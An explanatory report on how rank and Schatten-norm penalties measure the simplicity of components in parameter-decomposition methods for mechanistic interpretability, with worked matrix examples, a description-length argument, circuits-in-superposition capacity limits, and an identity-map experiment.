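# Low-rank and norm penalties as measures of the simplicity of neural network components

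## What does it mean to ask that a part of a network be simple?

Low-rank and norm penalties are numerical scores that researchers use to keep the pieces simple when they split a neural network into parts. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from its weights, also called parameters. The weights have no labels and no obvious divisions, so anyone who wants to explain a network piece by piece must first decide what counts as a piece. In one recent family of methods, researchers write the weights as a sum, hoping that each term does one job. A single term could still be as complicated as the whole network, so they usually limit the rank of each term's matrices.

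### Weight matrices, rank and singular values

Each layer of a network has a list of numbers, called its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. A weight matrix turns the arrow at one layer into an arrow at the next. A nonlinear step usually follows, such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. It multiplies $u$ by the number $v \cdot x$ when applied to an input $x$, so the output is always a multiple of $u$, and the part of $x$ perpendicular to $v$ has no effect. Any other matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. The rank also equals the number of independent input directions that affect the output, and the number of independent directions in the output.

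A small case shows how this works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}6 & -4\\ 8 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1,0)$ comes out as $(6,8)$, an arrow of length 10. The input $(0,1)$ comes out as $(-4,3)$, of length 5. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, since $6\times(-4)+8\times 3=0$. So $W$ carries one input direction to an output direction with strength 10, and a second, independent one with strength 5. These strengths are the singular values of $W$. Both differ from zero, so the rank is 2, and $W$ splits into two outer products:

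$$W=\begin{pmatrix}6\\8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-4\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Replacing the second column with $(3,4)$, half of the first, gives the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}$. This matrix sends the input $(1,-2)$ to zero and has a single non-zero singular value (about 11.2), so its rank is 1, even though none of its four entries is zero. Rank is the number of independent directions among the columns, and counting the non-zero weights would not have revealed the difference.

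In this example the reading directions lie along the axes, which isn't true in general. But every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it carries to perpendicular outputs. The singular value decomposition finds these directions and uses them to split the matrix into rank-one matrices. Infinitely many other sets of rank-one matrices also add up to $W$, including sets with more than two members, and the extra members matter.

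### Superposition, and why neurons make poor units

The most obvious parts of a network are its neurons, its layers and its attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites many earlier studies in which these units did not correspond to single computations. Many neurons, for example, respond to several unrelated things.

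A common explanation is superposition. A network in superposition stores more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in small ReLU networks, though they thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks. A network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions.

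Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the geometry of such a case. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane at 120° to one another, one for each feature. If only one feature is on, with strength $t$, reading along the three arrows gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. But if all three features are on equally, the arrows cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features on. The arrangement works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are on at once.

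A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues rotate two features with perpendicular directions by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Mixed responses are therefore only weak evidence for superposition, though they are decent evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis.

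Superposition also makes singular value decomposition a poor way to divide a weight matrix into parts. In one version of the toy network, five input features pass through a two-dimensional bottleneck, so the first weight matrix has two rows and five columns. Its rank is 2, so the decomposition gives at most two parts, although it is more natural to divide the matrix into five, one for each feature. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) define each part as the outer product of a column and its input axis, and the five parts add up to the matrix. When only one feature is on, its part can replace the whole matrix and the output barely changes, because the interference from the other columns should fall below the ReLU's threshold. The right division therefore depends on what the network computes downstream and on which inputs occur together, and neither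 can be determined from the matrix alone.

### A network as a sum of components

Those five parts all belong to one matrix. For the general case, Braun and colleagues flatten every weight matrix of the network and join them into one vector, $\theta$. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ add up to $\theta$. A component can be zero almost everywhere, or it can have nonzero entries in every layer. Its entries within any one layer form a matrix, which may have any rank.

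Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in parameter space implements this storage, even though it might involve several neurons scattered over several layers. On inputs that call on the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs, deleting the vector should make no difference. This deletion is called an ablation, and a partial ablation scales the component down instead of removing it. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, compared such a component to a car's brakes when he spoke to Daniel Filan in episode 41 (2025) of the podcast AXRP. Removing the brakes would make no difference on a stretch of road where you don't use them, but it would at the next red light.

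If components behave like this, they are candidates for mechanisms, the parts of the learned algorithm that each do one job. A mechanism can be as small as a single isolated logic gate, an example Apollo Research gives in a plain-language summary of its paper.

### Three requirements, and what goes wrong without the third

Plenty of useless sums also add up to $\theta$. Braun and colleagues therefore ask for three properties:

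- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- Minimality: reproducing the network's output on any one input takes as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Faithfulness requires a decomposition to match the network's weights, which is stricter than matching its behavior, since networks with different weights can behave identically. It is still easy to cheat. Suppose someone trains a set of unrelated expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and adds a last component equal to whatever is left when the experts are subtracted from $\theta$. The components sum exactly to $\theta$ and one expert suffices on every input, but the experts may have nothing to do with how the original network works. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues also require the output to stay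 the same when the inactive components are partly ablated, in any combination. In the example, keeping half of an inactive expert and half of the leftover would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues later made a version of this a separate requirement and left the wording of the simplicity requirement unchanged.

Without a simplicity requirement, a decomposition could consist of a single component that is the entire network. It would sum to the original weights and use one component on every input, the fewest possible for a decomposition that does anything. It would also pass the ablation test, since there would be no inactive components to ablate. Sharkey gave Filan this example to explain the third term, simplicity. The decomposition scores perfectly on the other criteria, but it doesn't break the network into steps anyone could understand. In the training objective of Braun and colleagues,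 the simplicity term has a weight, and if that weight is zero, all the components merge and the method returns the original network.

It is just as easy to fail in the opposite way, by making every weight its own component. Each component is then a rank-one matrix in a single layer, about as simple as a component can be, and the components sum exactly to the original weights, but a typical input needs a huge number of them. Minimality rules this out, and a usable decomposition has to sit somewhere between the two extremes.

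Filan suggested a less extreme candidate to Sharkey, with one component per layer, so that a three-layer network has three components. It was not obvious to him that any other decomposition could be simpler. Sharkey answered that it depends on the inputs. If every neuron is active on every input, the layers amount to a chain of linear maps and there are no finer components to find. If half of each layer serves one kind of input and half serves another, splitting each layer in two gives six components. Only three are used on any one input, and each has half the rank of a full layer. The split is simpler only because simplicity is measured over the components used on each input.

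Nothing in the method favors separating two parts that always act together. Filan worried that a car's speedometer and steering wheel would come out as one component. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and he agreed that one has to look at all the cases in which one mechanism might act without the other. That seems right, and it means that a component is simple only relative to a set of inputs. Sharkey also had not decided whether a natural network has one true set of mechanisms, or whether the "simplest" explanation is just the one people would prefer.

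None of this defines "computational machinery". Braun and colleagues measure it by adding up the ranks of a component's weight matrices. A component that writes to one direction in one layer scores 1. The full argument for this choice relies on description length, the number of bits needed to state something under a chosen code.

### One training step

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues built on these requirements, starts from random components and improves them by gradient descent. Testing every combination of ablations on every input would take too much computation, so each step uses a shortcut.

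First, run the original network on an input $x$ and estimate how much each component contributed to the output. The estimate, or attribution, is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\right)^2}$$

where $f_o(x)$ is the $o$-th of the network's $d$ outputs. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_o(x)$ records how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Deleting $P_c$ shifts the weights by $-P_c$, so the product inside the brackets is, up to sign, a straight-line guess at the effect of the deletion. The formula then takes the root mean square over all outputs.

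The second step is to keep the $k$ components with the largest attributions and drop the others. In practice $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

Third, add up the surviving components and run the network again with only those as its weights.

The fourth step compares the two outputs and adjusts the surviving components to shrink the gap. This makes them better at handling the input, which should raise their attributions on the same or similar inputs later, and over many steps the components specialise. Two further terms in the objective pull the sum of all components towards the original weights and reduce the rank of the active ones. Because rank takes only whole-number values, it gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so the second term instead penalises a Schatten norm, which is computed from the singular values.

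The least reliable step in this sequence is the straight-line guess. Sharkey's example is an attention head that concentrates so heavily on one word that a small change to the weights does nothing, while removing them entirely would change the output a lot. The attribution would then be close to zero even though the component matters. He told Filan that the team was not committed to gradient attributions, and within months *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with a learned estimate of how far one can ablate each part.

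Sharkey was only a little more committed to rank. He called it a "fairly reasonable" notion of using little machinery and said the team was not fully happy with it. That is understandable, because an identity map on ten dimensions, which leaves its input unchanged, has rank 10. An arbitrary rotation and rescaling of those dimensions has the same rank, while an outer product has rank 1. Is rank a good measure of simplicity, or only a convenient one? What is lost by enforcing low rank if some of a network's computations need many directions at once?

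## Why should the rank of a matrix count as its complexity?

Two arguments connect rank to the amount of computational machinery in a component, but they support different conclusions about it. The first is based on the number of bits needed to report what a network did on an input. The second is based on how many circuits, meaning small networks that each do one task, can share the weights of a larger network.

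### The length of a report

The first argument starts from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues apply it to one input at a time. They imagine describing, for each input, how much every component contributed to the output, and they look for the decomposition that makes these descriptions shortest on average. APD estimates these contributions, called attributions, during training.

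Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. If there are $C$ components and each attribution is written with $\alpha$ bits of precision, listing all the attributions in order takes $C\alpha$ bits per input. With $C=1024$ and $\alpha=8$, that is 8,192 bits.

If most attributions are zero, listing only the nonzero ones takes fewer bits. Each entry then needs an index of $\log_2 C$ bits to identify its component (10 bits here, since $2^{10}=1024$), followed by the attribution. Each entry takes 18 bits, so a report with 20 active components takes 360. The list is shorter than the full set of attributions as long as no more than 455 components are active at once. Under this code, a report is short when few components are active, which is the minimality requirement. Rank does not affect the length yet, because every component has the same rank.

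Braun and colleagues don't expect every mechanism to have rank one or to stay within one layer. They treat a rank-2 matrix as two rank-one matrices that are always active together. As two separate entries, these would take 36 bits. As one component they share an index but keep an attribution each, which takes 26. Extending this to any rank and any number of layers gives

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

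where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. The total is $\log_2 C$ times the number of active components, plus $\alpha$ times their combined rank. The first term is minimality and the second is simplicity, so one formula yields both requirements. Faithfulness remains a separate condition.

Rank makes some sense as a measure of complexity because it is how many numbers are needed to describe what a component does to an input when it is active. For a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, the single number $v\cdot x$ fully describes what the matrix did to the input $x$. A matrix of rank $r$ needs $r$ such numbers. A huge matrix full of non-zero weights can therefore still be simple in this sense, if its rank is low.

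Filan pointed out to Sharkey that the formula scores two components in the same layer as if their directions were unrelated, even when the components are similar. Sharkey was willing to accept this, since the aim is to find parts that are as unrelated as possible. He was less attached to the way the formula treats layers. A component with rank one in each of three layers scores $3\alpha$ plus the term for its index, because the formula adds up its rank in every layer. He said the team was open to measures that don't single out layers like this.

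### Merging two parts

Parts that are always active together are an easy case. The formula also determines how to treat parts that are often but not always active together, and this case shows what $\alpha$ does.

Take two rank-one parts, A and B, whose sum has rank 2. Each is active on $n$ inputs, and B is active on a fraction $q$ of A's inputs. Kept apart, they cost $2n(\alpha+\log_2 C)$ bits over the whole dataset. A merged component is active whenever either part is, which happens on $(2-q)n$ inputs, and it costs $2\alpha+\log_2 C$ bits each time. Merging therefore pays when

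$$(2-q)(2\alpha+\log_2 C)<2(\alpha+\log_2 C),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+\log_2 C}.$$

For $\alpha=8$ and $C=1024$, the threshold is $16/26$, or about 0.62. If two parts are each active on 100 inputs, describing them separately takes 3,600 bits. The merged component takes 3,120 bits if they share 80 inputs, so merging is worthwhile, but it needs 3,900 if they share only 50, so keeping them separate is better. Merging saves an index on each shared input, but it adds an attribution for the inactive part on each input where only one part is active.

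Whether to merge two components depends on how often each is active as well as how much they overlap. Suppose A is active on 100 inputs and B on only 10 of those. Separate entries take 1,980 bits, while a merged component takes 2,600. B therefore remains its own component, even though it is never active without A, because A is often active without B.

Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. With 1,024 components, the threshold rises from 0.17 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.93 at $\alpha=64$. A low $\alpha$ combines parts that only sometimes act together into a few large components, while a high $\alpha$ produces many small ones.

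At $\alpha=0$, attributions add nothing to the total, so everything merges into one component. Braun and colleagues say that all components become rank one as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. This is right for any two parts that are ever active separately. If two parts are only ever active together, merging them still saves one 10-bit index at any finite $\alpha$, although this saving becomes a negligible share of the total as $\alpha$ grows.

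Description length alone may not settle what value $\alpha$ should have. It can settle how many terms to use when fitting a polynomial to data, and Filan asked why it didn't also fix the number of components. Sharkey answered that with continuous quantities one must first hold something constant, such as the tolerated error, and then ask how short the description can get. Filan suggested rounding the network's parameters to a given number of bits and checking how much damage this does, which would at least tie the resolution to something measurable. Sharkey agreed that the team could improve on its current algorithm, but he doubted that there would be a single optimum. He expected a range of decompositions, each of which can improve on one count only by getting worse on another.

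The link to bits is looser still in APD's actual objective, where Braun and colleagues absorb $\log_2 C$ into a second adjustable weight, $\beta$, and replace the rank with a Schatten norm. The researcher chooses both weights. Bushnaq and colleagues later grouped rank-one subcomponents by description length, and they picked $\alpha$ based on a threshold for how often parts are active together. Starting from the threshold seems more honest, since a person can have an opinion about the threshold rather than $\alpha$.

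The threshold also depends oddly on $C$. With about a million components instead of 1,024, and $\alpha$ still at 8, it falls from 0.62 to 0.44, because indices get longer and omitting one shortens the description more. Adding components to the list can therefore mean that two parts should be merged when they would otherwise be kept separate, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Who needs the separate numbers?

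The formula includes no bits for describing weights. A rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns is the outer product of two vectors, and specifying it takes 1,999 independent numbers. The formula counts 8 bits for how much this matrix mattered on an input, but none for those numbers. It assumes the recipient already has the full list of components.

Penalizing the number of values needed to specify the weights would also favor low rank. A matrix of that size with rank $r$ takes $r(2000-r)$ numbers to specify, which is nearly proportional to $r$ for small ranks. But this penalty would apply once to the whole list rather than to each input, and it would depend on the size of each matrix, so it would lead to a different formula. Which description should be shortened is a separate question.

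A commenter raised a more serious problem in an online discussion of the paper. APD computes only one attribution per component, and reporting it takes $\alpha$ bits, so an active component should require $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits regardless of its rank. The commenter's intuition was that shortening the list of attributions can't constrain the components themselves.

One of the paper's authors confirmed that the idea was to encode a separate attribution for each rank-one piece. The calculation uses these attributions in a sense, since a component's estimated effect on each network output is the sum of the effects of its rank-one pieces. But the method doesn't have to store the individual terms, and the author conceded that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying.

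The reply illustrated the difficulty with an example in which Bob computes the attributions and sends them to Alice. If Alice only wants to know which components to switch on, Bob can add up the pieces and send her the totals. So she must want the separate numbers for something other than running a reduced network. She might be studying how causes spread through the network and want a short summary that she can unpack without much computation. The author offered this as one possibility and left the question open.

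If Bob may send totals, every active component takes the same number of bits, and merging two components saves bits as soon as they share a single input. The decomposition that takes the fewest bits is then the entire network as one component, which the simplicity requirement is meant to prevent. So only the rank term keeps components small, and it rests on the assumption that somebody wants one number for each rank-one piece.

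The commenter didn't think this mattered much, since one can add a rank penalty as a natural measure of simplicity without deriving it from anything, though this makes the method slightly less unified conceptually. APD is probably best read this way. But then low rank is an assumption about what simplicity means, and the derivation mainly shows how to weigh it against the number of active components.

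### Room for many circuits

The second argument comes from *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). In it, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel showed how to combine $T$ small networks, each with $n$ parameters, into one large network that performs all of their tasks, provided that any one input requires only $k$ of the small networks. The large network needs about $kTn$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of tasks it can perform therefore grows with its number of weights, which is usually much larger than its number of neurons.

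*Circuits in Superposition* suggests that no construction is likely to do much better, because every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify and the network can store those bits only in its parameters. Features can be in superposition, but a network can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters. The paper describes this as a lack of superposition in parameter space.

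The original error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise grew too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs the construction and arrives at much the same conclusion. It also makes the connection to rank easier to see. Let the large network have $D$ neurons per layer and each circuit $d$ neurons per layer, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Apart from the first layer, each weight matrix of the large network is

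$$W=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t\,w_t\,U_t$$

Here $U_t$ extracts the $d$ activations of circuit $t$ from the $D$ neurons, $w_t$ is the circuit's $d\times d$ weight matrix, and $E_t$ maps the result back to the $D$ neurons. The circuit's term in the sum is a $D\times D$ matrix, but its rank is at most $d$ because everything the circuit does in this layer passes through $d$ numbers. If real networks look like this, they are sums of low-rank parts, and parameter decomposition tries to recover those parts.

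The circuits have to share neurons, and sharing produces noise. An active circuit leaks a little into the inactive ones, and at the next layer some of this comes back to the active circuits as an error. ReLUs remove most of it, since a neuron used only by inactive circuits stays at zero if the leak is small. The remaining error in an active circuit has a typical size of about $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$, where $z$ is the number of circuits active at once, and it grows slowly with depth. Keeping it below the signal in every circuit on every input limits the number of circuits to roughly

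$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. Take $D=4096$ and $z=4$. The formula allows about 65,000 circuits of width 4, but only 256 circuits of width 64. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with $D$, so computing with features is far more expensive than storing them.

Depth matters too, though less than width. A circuit that occupies $\ell$ layers has $\ell d^2$ weights, while a large network with $L$ layers has $LD^2$. If the circuits together can't have more weights than the network, at most $LD^2/(\ell d^2)$ of them fit. Halving the number of layers each circuit occupies doubles this limit, while halving the width quadruples it. A large number of circuits can therefore coexist only if most of them are low-rank or confined to a few layers. Braun and colleagues use this reasoning to predict that components will tend to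 have low rank, since the weights could not otherwise hold all the components that computing in superposition requires.

### What the capacity argument leaves open

The limit applies to all the circuits together. A network with only a few circuits doesn't need to keep their ranks low, and a network with thousands can still contain a few of high rank if the others leave enough space. The argument also doesn't favor rank one over rank five. A circuit's width can be any small number, and Bushnaq and Mendel note that its internal representations need not be one-dimensional.

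The construction also assumes that few circuits are active on any one input, that inactive circuits tolerate some noise, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The last assumption mostly simplifies the calculation, but the first two are essential. Bushnaq and Mendel think real networks probably don't work exactly like this, and they don't know whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead training to produce such circuits.

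*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a test in which a network performs many rotations of two-dimensional inputs, each under its own condition. Even with hand-written weights, the framework worked only where $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, for $T$ circuits of width $d$ in a layer of width $D$. The circuits need superposition only if they have more neurons in total than the layer does, which means $T > D/d$. Both conditions can hold only if the layer is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

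Rank also doesn't measure bits, the scarce quantity in the information-theoretic version of the argument. An identity map on 64 dimensions has rank 64 but takes almost no bits to specify. In the noise calculation, however, the map does count as wide, because the error depends on $d$ whatever the circuit computes.

If all its assumptions hold, the capacity argument implies that mechanisms in a network that computes many things in superposition are probably low-rank, so a rank penalty is a sensible guide when searching for them. It doesn't imply that a low-rank mechanism is simpler than a high-rank one. That claim comes from the description-length argument and depends on Alice wanting her separate numbers.

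The same theory predicts that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, a property that rank can't detect. The repaired construction builds this in, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. One of its authors trained small networks to see whether this happens without being built in. With a single computational layer, the circuits did not connect sparsely to neurons, but they did when she added noise to the inputs to imitate the conditions in later layers. She called these results preliminary. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a paper on dense circuits in a toy model, also notes that theoretical constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights, meaning that nearly all of a circuit's weights are zero or negligible.

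A rank-one matrix can connect to ten neurons or to all 4,096, and a penalty on rank alone does not favor the sparser matrix. This is a shortcoming if sparse connections are part of what allows circuits to share a network.

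## How does a Schatten norm stand in for rank, and where does it misbehave?

Rank takes only whole-number values, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A matrix with singular values 1 and $\varepsilon$ has rank 2 whether $\varepsilon$ is a half or a billionth, and rank 1 only when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. Training could therefore shrink $\varepsilon$ almost to zero without changing the rank. Minimizing rank directly isn't practical either. *Fixed Point and Bregman Iterative Methods for Matrix Rank Minimization* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

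The usual way out is to penalise a quantity that falls smoothly as the smaller singular values approach zero.

### Powers of the singular values

For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, the Schatten-$p$ penalty is

$$S_p(M)=\sum_m \sigma_m^{\,p}$$

The Schatten norm proper is the $p$-th root of this sum, but APD leaves the root out. (For $p$ below 1 mathematicians call it a quasi-norm, because the norm of a sum can then exceed the sum of the norms.)

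At $p=2$ the penalty is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries, or the squared Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F^2$. At $p=1$ it is the nuclear norm, $\|M\|_*$. As $p$ approaches zero, the contribution of each non-zero singular value approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank. The first example matrix in this report has singular values 10 and 5, so its penalty is 125 at $p=2$, 15 at $p=1$ and 2 in the limit.

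Comparing two matrices with Frobenius norm 1 shows why small values of $p$ favor low rank. One has a single nonzero singular value, and the other has four equal nonzero singular values.

| $p$ | Singular values (1, 0, 0, 0) | Singular values (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.14 |
| ½ | 1 | 2.83 |
| towards 0 | 1 | 4 |

The penalty is the same for both matrices at $p=2$. At $p=1$ it is twice as large for the second matrix as for the first, and this ratio grows towards the ratio of their ranks as $p$ falls.

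Braun and colleagues used $p=0.9$ in most of their experiments and $p=1$ in the rest, so they stayed near the nuclear norm. For a matrix with $r$ equal singular values and Frobenius norm 1, the penalty is $r^{1-p/2}$. At $p=0.9$, the penalty for such a matrix of rank 100 is about 12.6 times that for a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm, whereas its rank would contribute 100 times as much to the description-length formula. If a component instead has to carry each of its directions at strength 1, as an identity map does, the penalty equals the rank for every $p$.

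The choice of $p$ also determines how strongly the penalty pushes each singular value toward zero during training. The slope of $\sigma^p$ is $p\sigma^{p-1}$. At $p=2$, the slope fades as $\sigma$ shrinks, so small singular values get smaller without reaching zero. At $p=1$, the slope is constant, which is enough to push small singular values to zero. For $p<1$, the slope is steepest for the smallest singular values.

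Shrinking strong directions is an unwanted side effect of the penalty. *Flexible Low-Rank Statistical Modeling with Side Information* (2013) notes that the nuclear norm sets many singular values to zero and shrinks the others. A smaller $p$ shrinks the remaining values less. Suppose we approximate a matrix with singular values 10 and 5 by another matrix $X$, minimising half the squared Frobenius distance between them plus $\lambda S_p(X)$. When $\lambda$ is just large enough to remove the weaker direction, the stronger singular value falls from 10 to 5 at $p=1$, to about 6.6 at $p=0.9$, and only to 9 at $p=½$. Braun and colleagues found that APD's components were somewhat smaller than the weights they should have matched, though a penalty is only one possible cause.

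The main reason to use $p=1$ is that the nuclear norm is convex, which means that its graph has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) describes it as the tightest convex lower bound on rank for matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. Convexity matters a lot when the rest of the problem is convex too. It matters less for APD, because a network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so the search can get stuck even with a convex penalty.

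When theoretical guarantees are not needed, $p$ below 1 often works better. Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm*, tested this on matrices with missing entries. One test used noisy 500-by-500 matrices of true rank 20, with 40% of the entries hidden, and allowed the algorithm up to 30 rank-one terms. The median solution had rank 20 for both $p=0.5$ and $p=0.3$. In all the simulated cases they examined, a nuclear-norm method recovered the hidden entries less accurately than methods with $p$ below 1.

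These are good results, but the task is easier than APD's in one respect. The visible entries fix the approximate size of the matrix, so the algorithm can't lower its penalty much by shrinking the matrix. In APD, only the sum of the components has a known target.

### Doing without the singular values

A singular value decomposition of a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns takes on the order of a billion operations. APD would need one for every matrix in every component at every training step. Braun and colleagues avoid this by never storing a component's matrices whole. They store the part of component $c$ in layer $l$ as a sum of outer products:

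$$P_{c,l}=\sum_m u_{c,l,m}\,v_{c,l,m}^\top$$

The single non-zero singular value of an outer product $uv^\top$ is the length of $u$ times the length of $v$. For $(3,4)$ and $(2,1)$, for example, it is $5\times\sqrt5$, or about 11.2. So the penalty can use these products of lengths where it would otherwise need singular values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\;\sum_{l,m}\big(\|u_{c,l,m}\|\,\|v_{c,l,m}\|\big)^p$$

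For one large matrix with 1,000 pairs of vectors, this takes a few million operations.

The products of lengths are usually not the singular values of the sum, since the pairs can overlap. But Giampouras and colleagues prove that the factorised penalty is never lower than the true one, and that the two are equal when the pairs are the singular vectors, suitably scaled. Their proof uses a result from the 1970s that, for $p$ at or below 1, the Schatten penalty of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their penalties. Applying this repeatedly, splitting off one outer product at a time, shows that the true penalty of the matrix is at most the sum of the penalties of the individual outer products.

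The factorised penalty depends on how a matrix is split into outer products. The matrix with rows $(6,-4)$ and $(8,3)$ has singular values 10 and 5. Splitting it by rows gives two outer products with strengths of about 7.2 and 8.5, so the penalty at $p=1$ is 15.8. Splitting it by columns, which for this matrix is the singular value decomposition, gives strengths of 10 and 5, so the penalty is 15. Gradient descent can lower the penalty without changing the matrix by moving the factors from the first split towards the second. Braun and colleagues say that the penalty therefore pushes the factors to become proportional to the singular vectors.

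This is right for $p$ below 1, but at $p=1$ the incentive can disappear before the factors are perpendicular. The three arrows at 120° from the discussion of superposition are an example. The outer product of each arrow with itself, scaled by two thirds, gives three matrices that add up to the two-dimensional identity. Their factorised penalty at $p=1$ is $3\times\tfrac23=2$, which is also the nuclear norm of the identity, so the penalty doesn't favor two perpendicular directions over these three. At $p=0.9$ it slightly favors the perpendicular pair, with a penalty of 2 against 2.08 for the three arrows. At $p=1$ the penalty equals the nuclear norm for both sets of factors, but the three arrows use three non-zero pairs for a matrix of rank two, so counting the non-zero pairs in a trained component doesn't reliably give its rank.

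Giampouras and colleagues show that, under some conditions, factorising doesn't create new places for training to get stuck, because a local minimum in terms of the factors is also a local minimum in terms of the matrix. One condition is that the factors have more columns than the solution needs. At $p=1$, half the sum of the squared entries of $u$ and $v$ has the same minimum as the product of their lengths, which is how ordinary weight decay can act as a hidden rank penalty.

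### Small matrices count as simple

Multiplying a matrix by a positive number $t$ does not change its rank but multiplies its Schatten-$p$ penalty by $t^p$. Suppose we shrink the matrix with singular values (½, ½, ½, ½) by a factor of 100. Each singular value is now 0.005, and the penalty at $p=0.9$ is $4\times0.005^{0.9}$, or about 0.03. The rank-one matrix from the table has a penalty of 1, so by this measure the shrunken matrix is far simpler, although it still has rank 4.

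A smaller $p$ reduces the problem, but slowly. At $p=½$ the shrunken matrix still has a penalty of only 0.28. Its penalty exceeds that of the rank-one matrix only when $p$ is below about 0.26, and a matrix shrunk further would need an even smaller $p$.

The nuclear norm is a tight lower bound on rank when no singular value exceeds 1. If the largest singular value is greater than 1, one has to divide the norm by it to get a lower bound. For example, a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10 has a nuclear norm of 10, which is well above its rank. The nuclear norm also depends on how one measures lengths in the input and output spaces, so rescaling between layers can change it while the rank stays the same.

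This is a known problem in low-rank modeling generally. *Low-Rank Tensor Completion Based on Fractional Regularization with Ky Fan p-k Norm* (2026) discusses penalties that subtract the Frobenius norm from the nuclear norm. These also grow in proportion to the singular values, which is inconsistent with rank, according to the paper. It adds that such penalties can make results sensitive to the scale of the data, especially when the scale is unknown or varies between blocks, and it uses a ratio instead.

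An APD decomposition is close to that worst case, since the components can differ widely in size and nobody knows the right sizes beforehand. For example, if two rank-one mechanisms have strengths 10 and 0.1, each adds the same number of bits to the description-length formula when it is active, but the penalty at $p=0.9$ is about 63 times as large for the stronger one.

The same coefficient on the simplicity term, $\alpha$, can therefore have different effects in different networks. Doubling all the weights of a network and its components quadruples the faithfulness error but less than doubles the simplicity penalty. Braun and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 20 in their toy experiments. Differences in scale probably don't explain all of this range, because the experiments also differed in other ways. They report that the coefficients on the loss terms strongly affected the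 outcome, while changing $p$ usually made little difference. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes APD as impractical because it requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to such settings.

The minimality term normally stops APD from shrinking all its components, because it requires the few active ones to reproduce the original output by themselves, which tiny components can't do. The faithfulness term alone isn't enough, since many small components can add up to the right weights. So the Schatten penalty favors low rank only if the minimality term has enough weight to keep the active components at a useful size.

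### What happened to the identity map

The forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* tested this by applying APD to about the simplest network possible, a single identity map. Inputs were drawn uniformly from a sphere, so no input direction was special. The components were sums of outer products, as in the original method. The faithfulness error quickly fell close to zero, so the main thing left to vary was the balance between minimality and simplicity.

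Braun and colleagues argue that APD should represent a $d$-dimensional linear map as a single $d$-dimensional component, however many components are available. If each input uses all $d$ dimensions, splitting the map into smaller pieces doesn't reduce what any one input needs. One of them made the same prediction in the comments on the announcement post, *attribution based parameter decomposition*, but added "provided it's tuned right".

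The study's results roughly matched this when minimality had a high weight. The active components reproduced the output well and had high rank, and APD seemed to use the same ones on every input. The author counted this as a success because components that are always active together can be added up, although APD had not added them itself.

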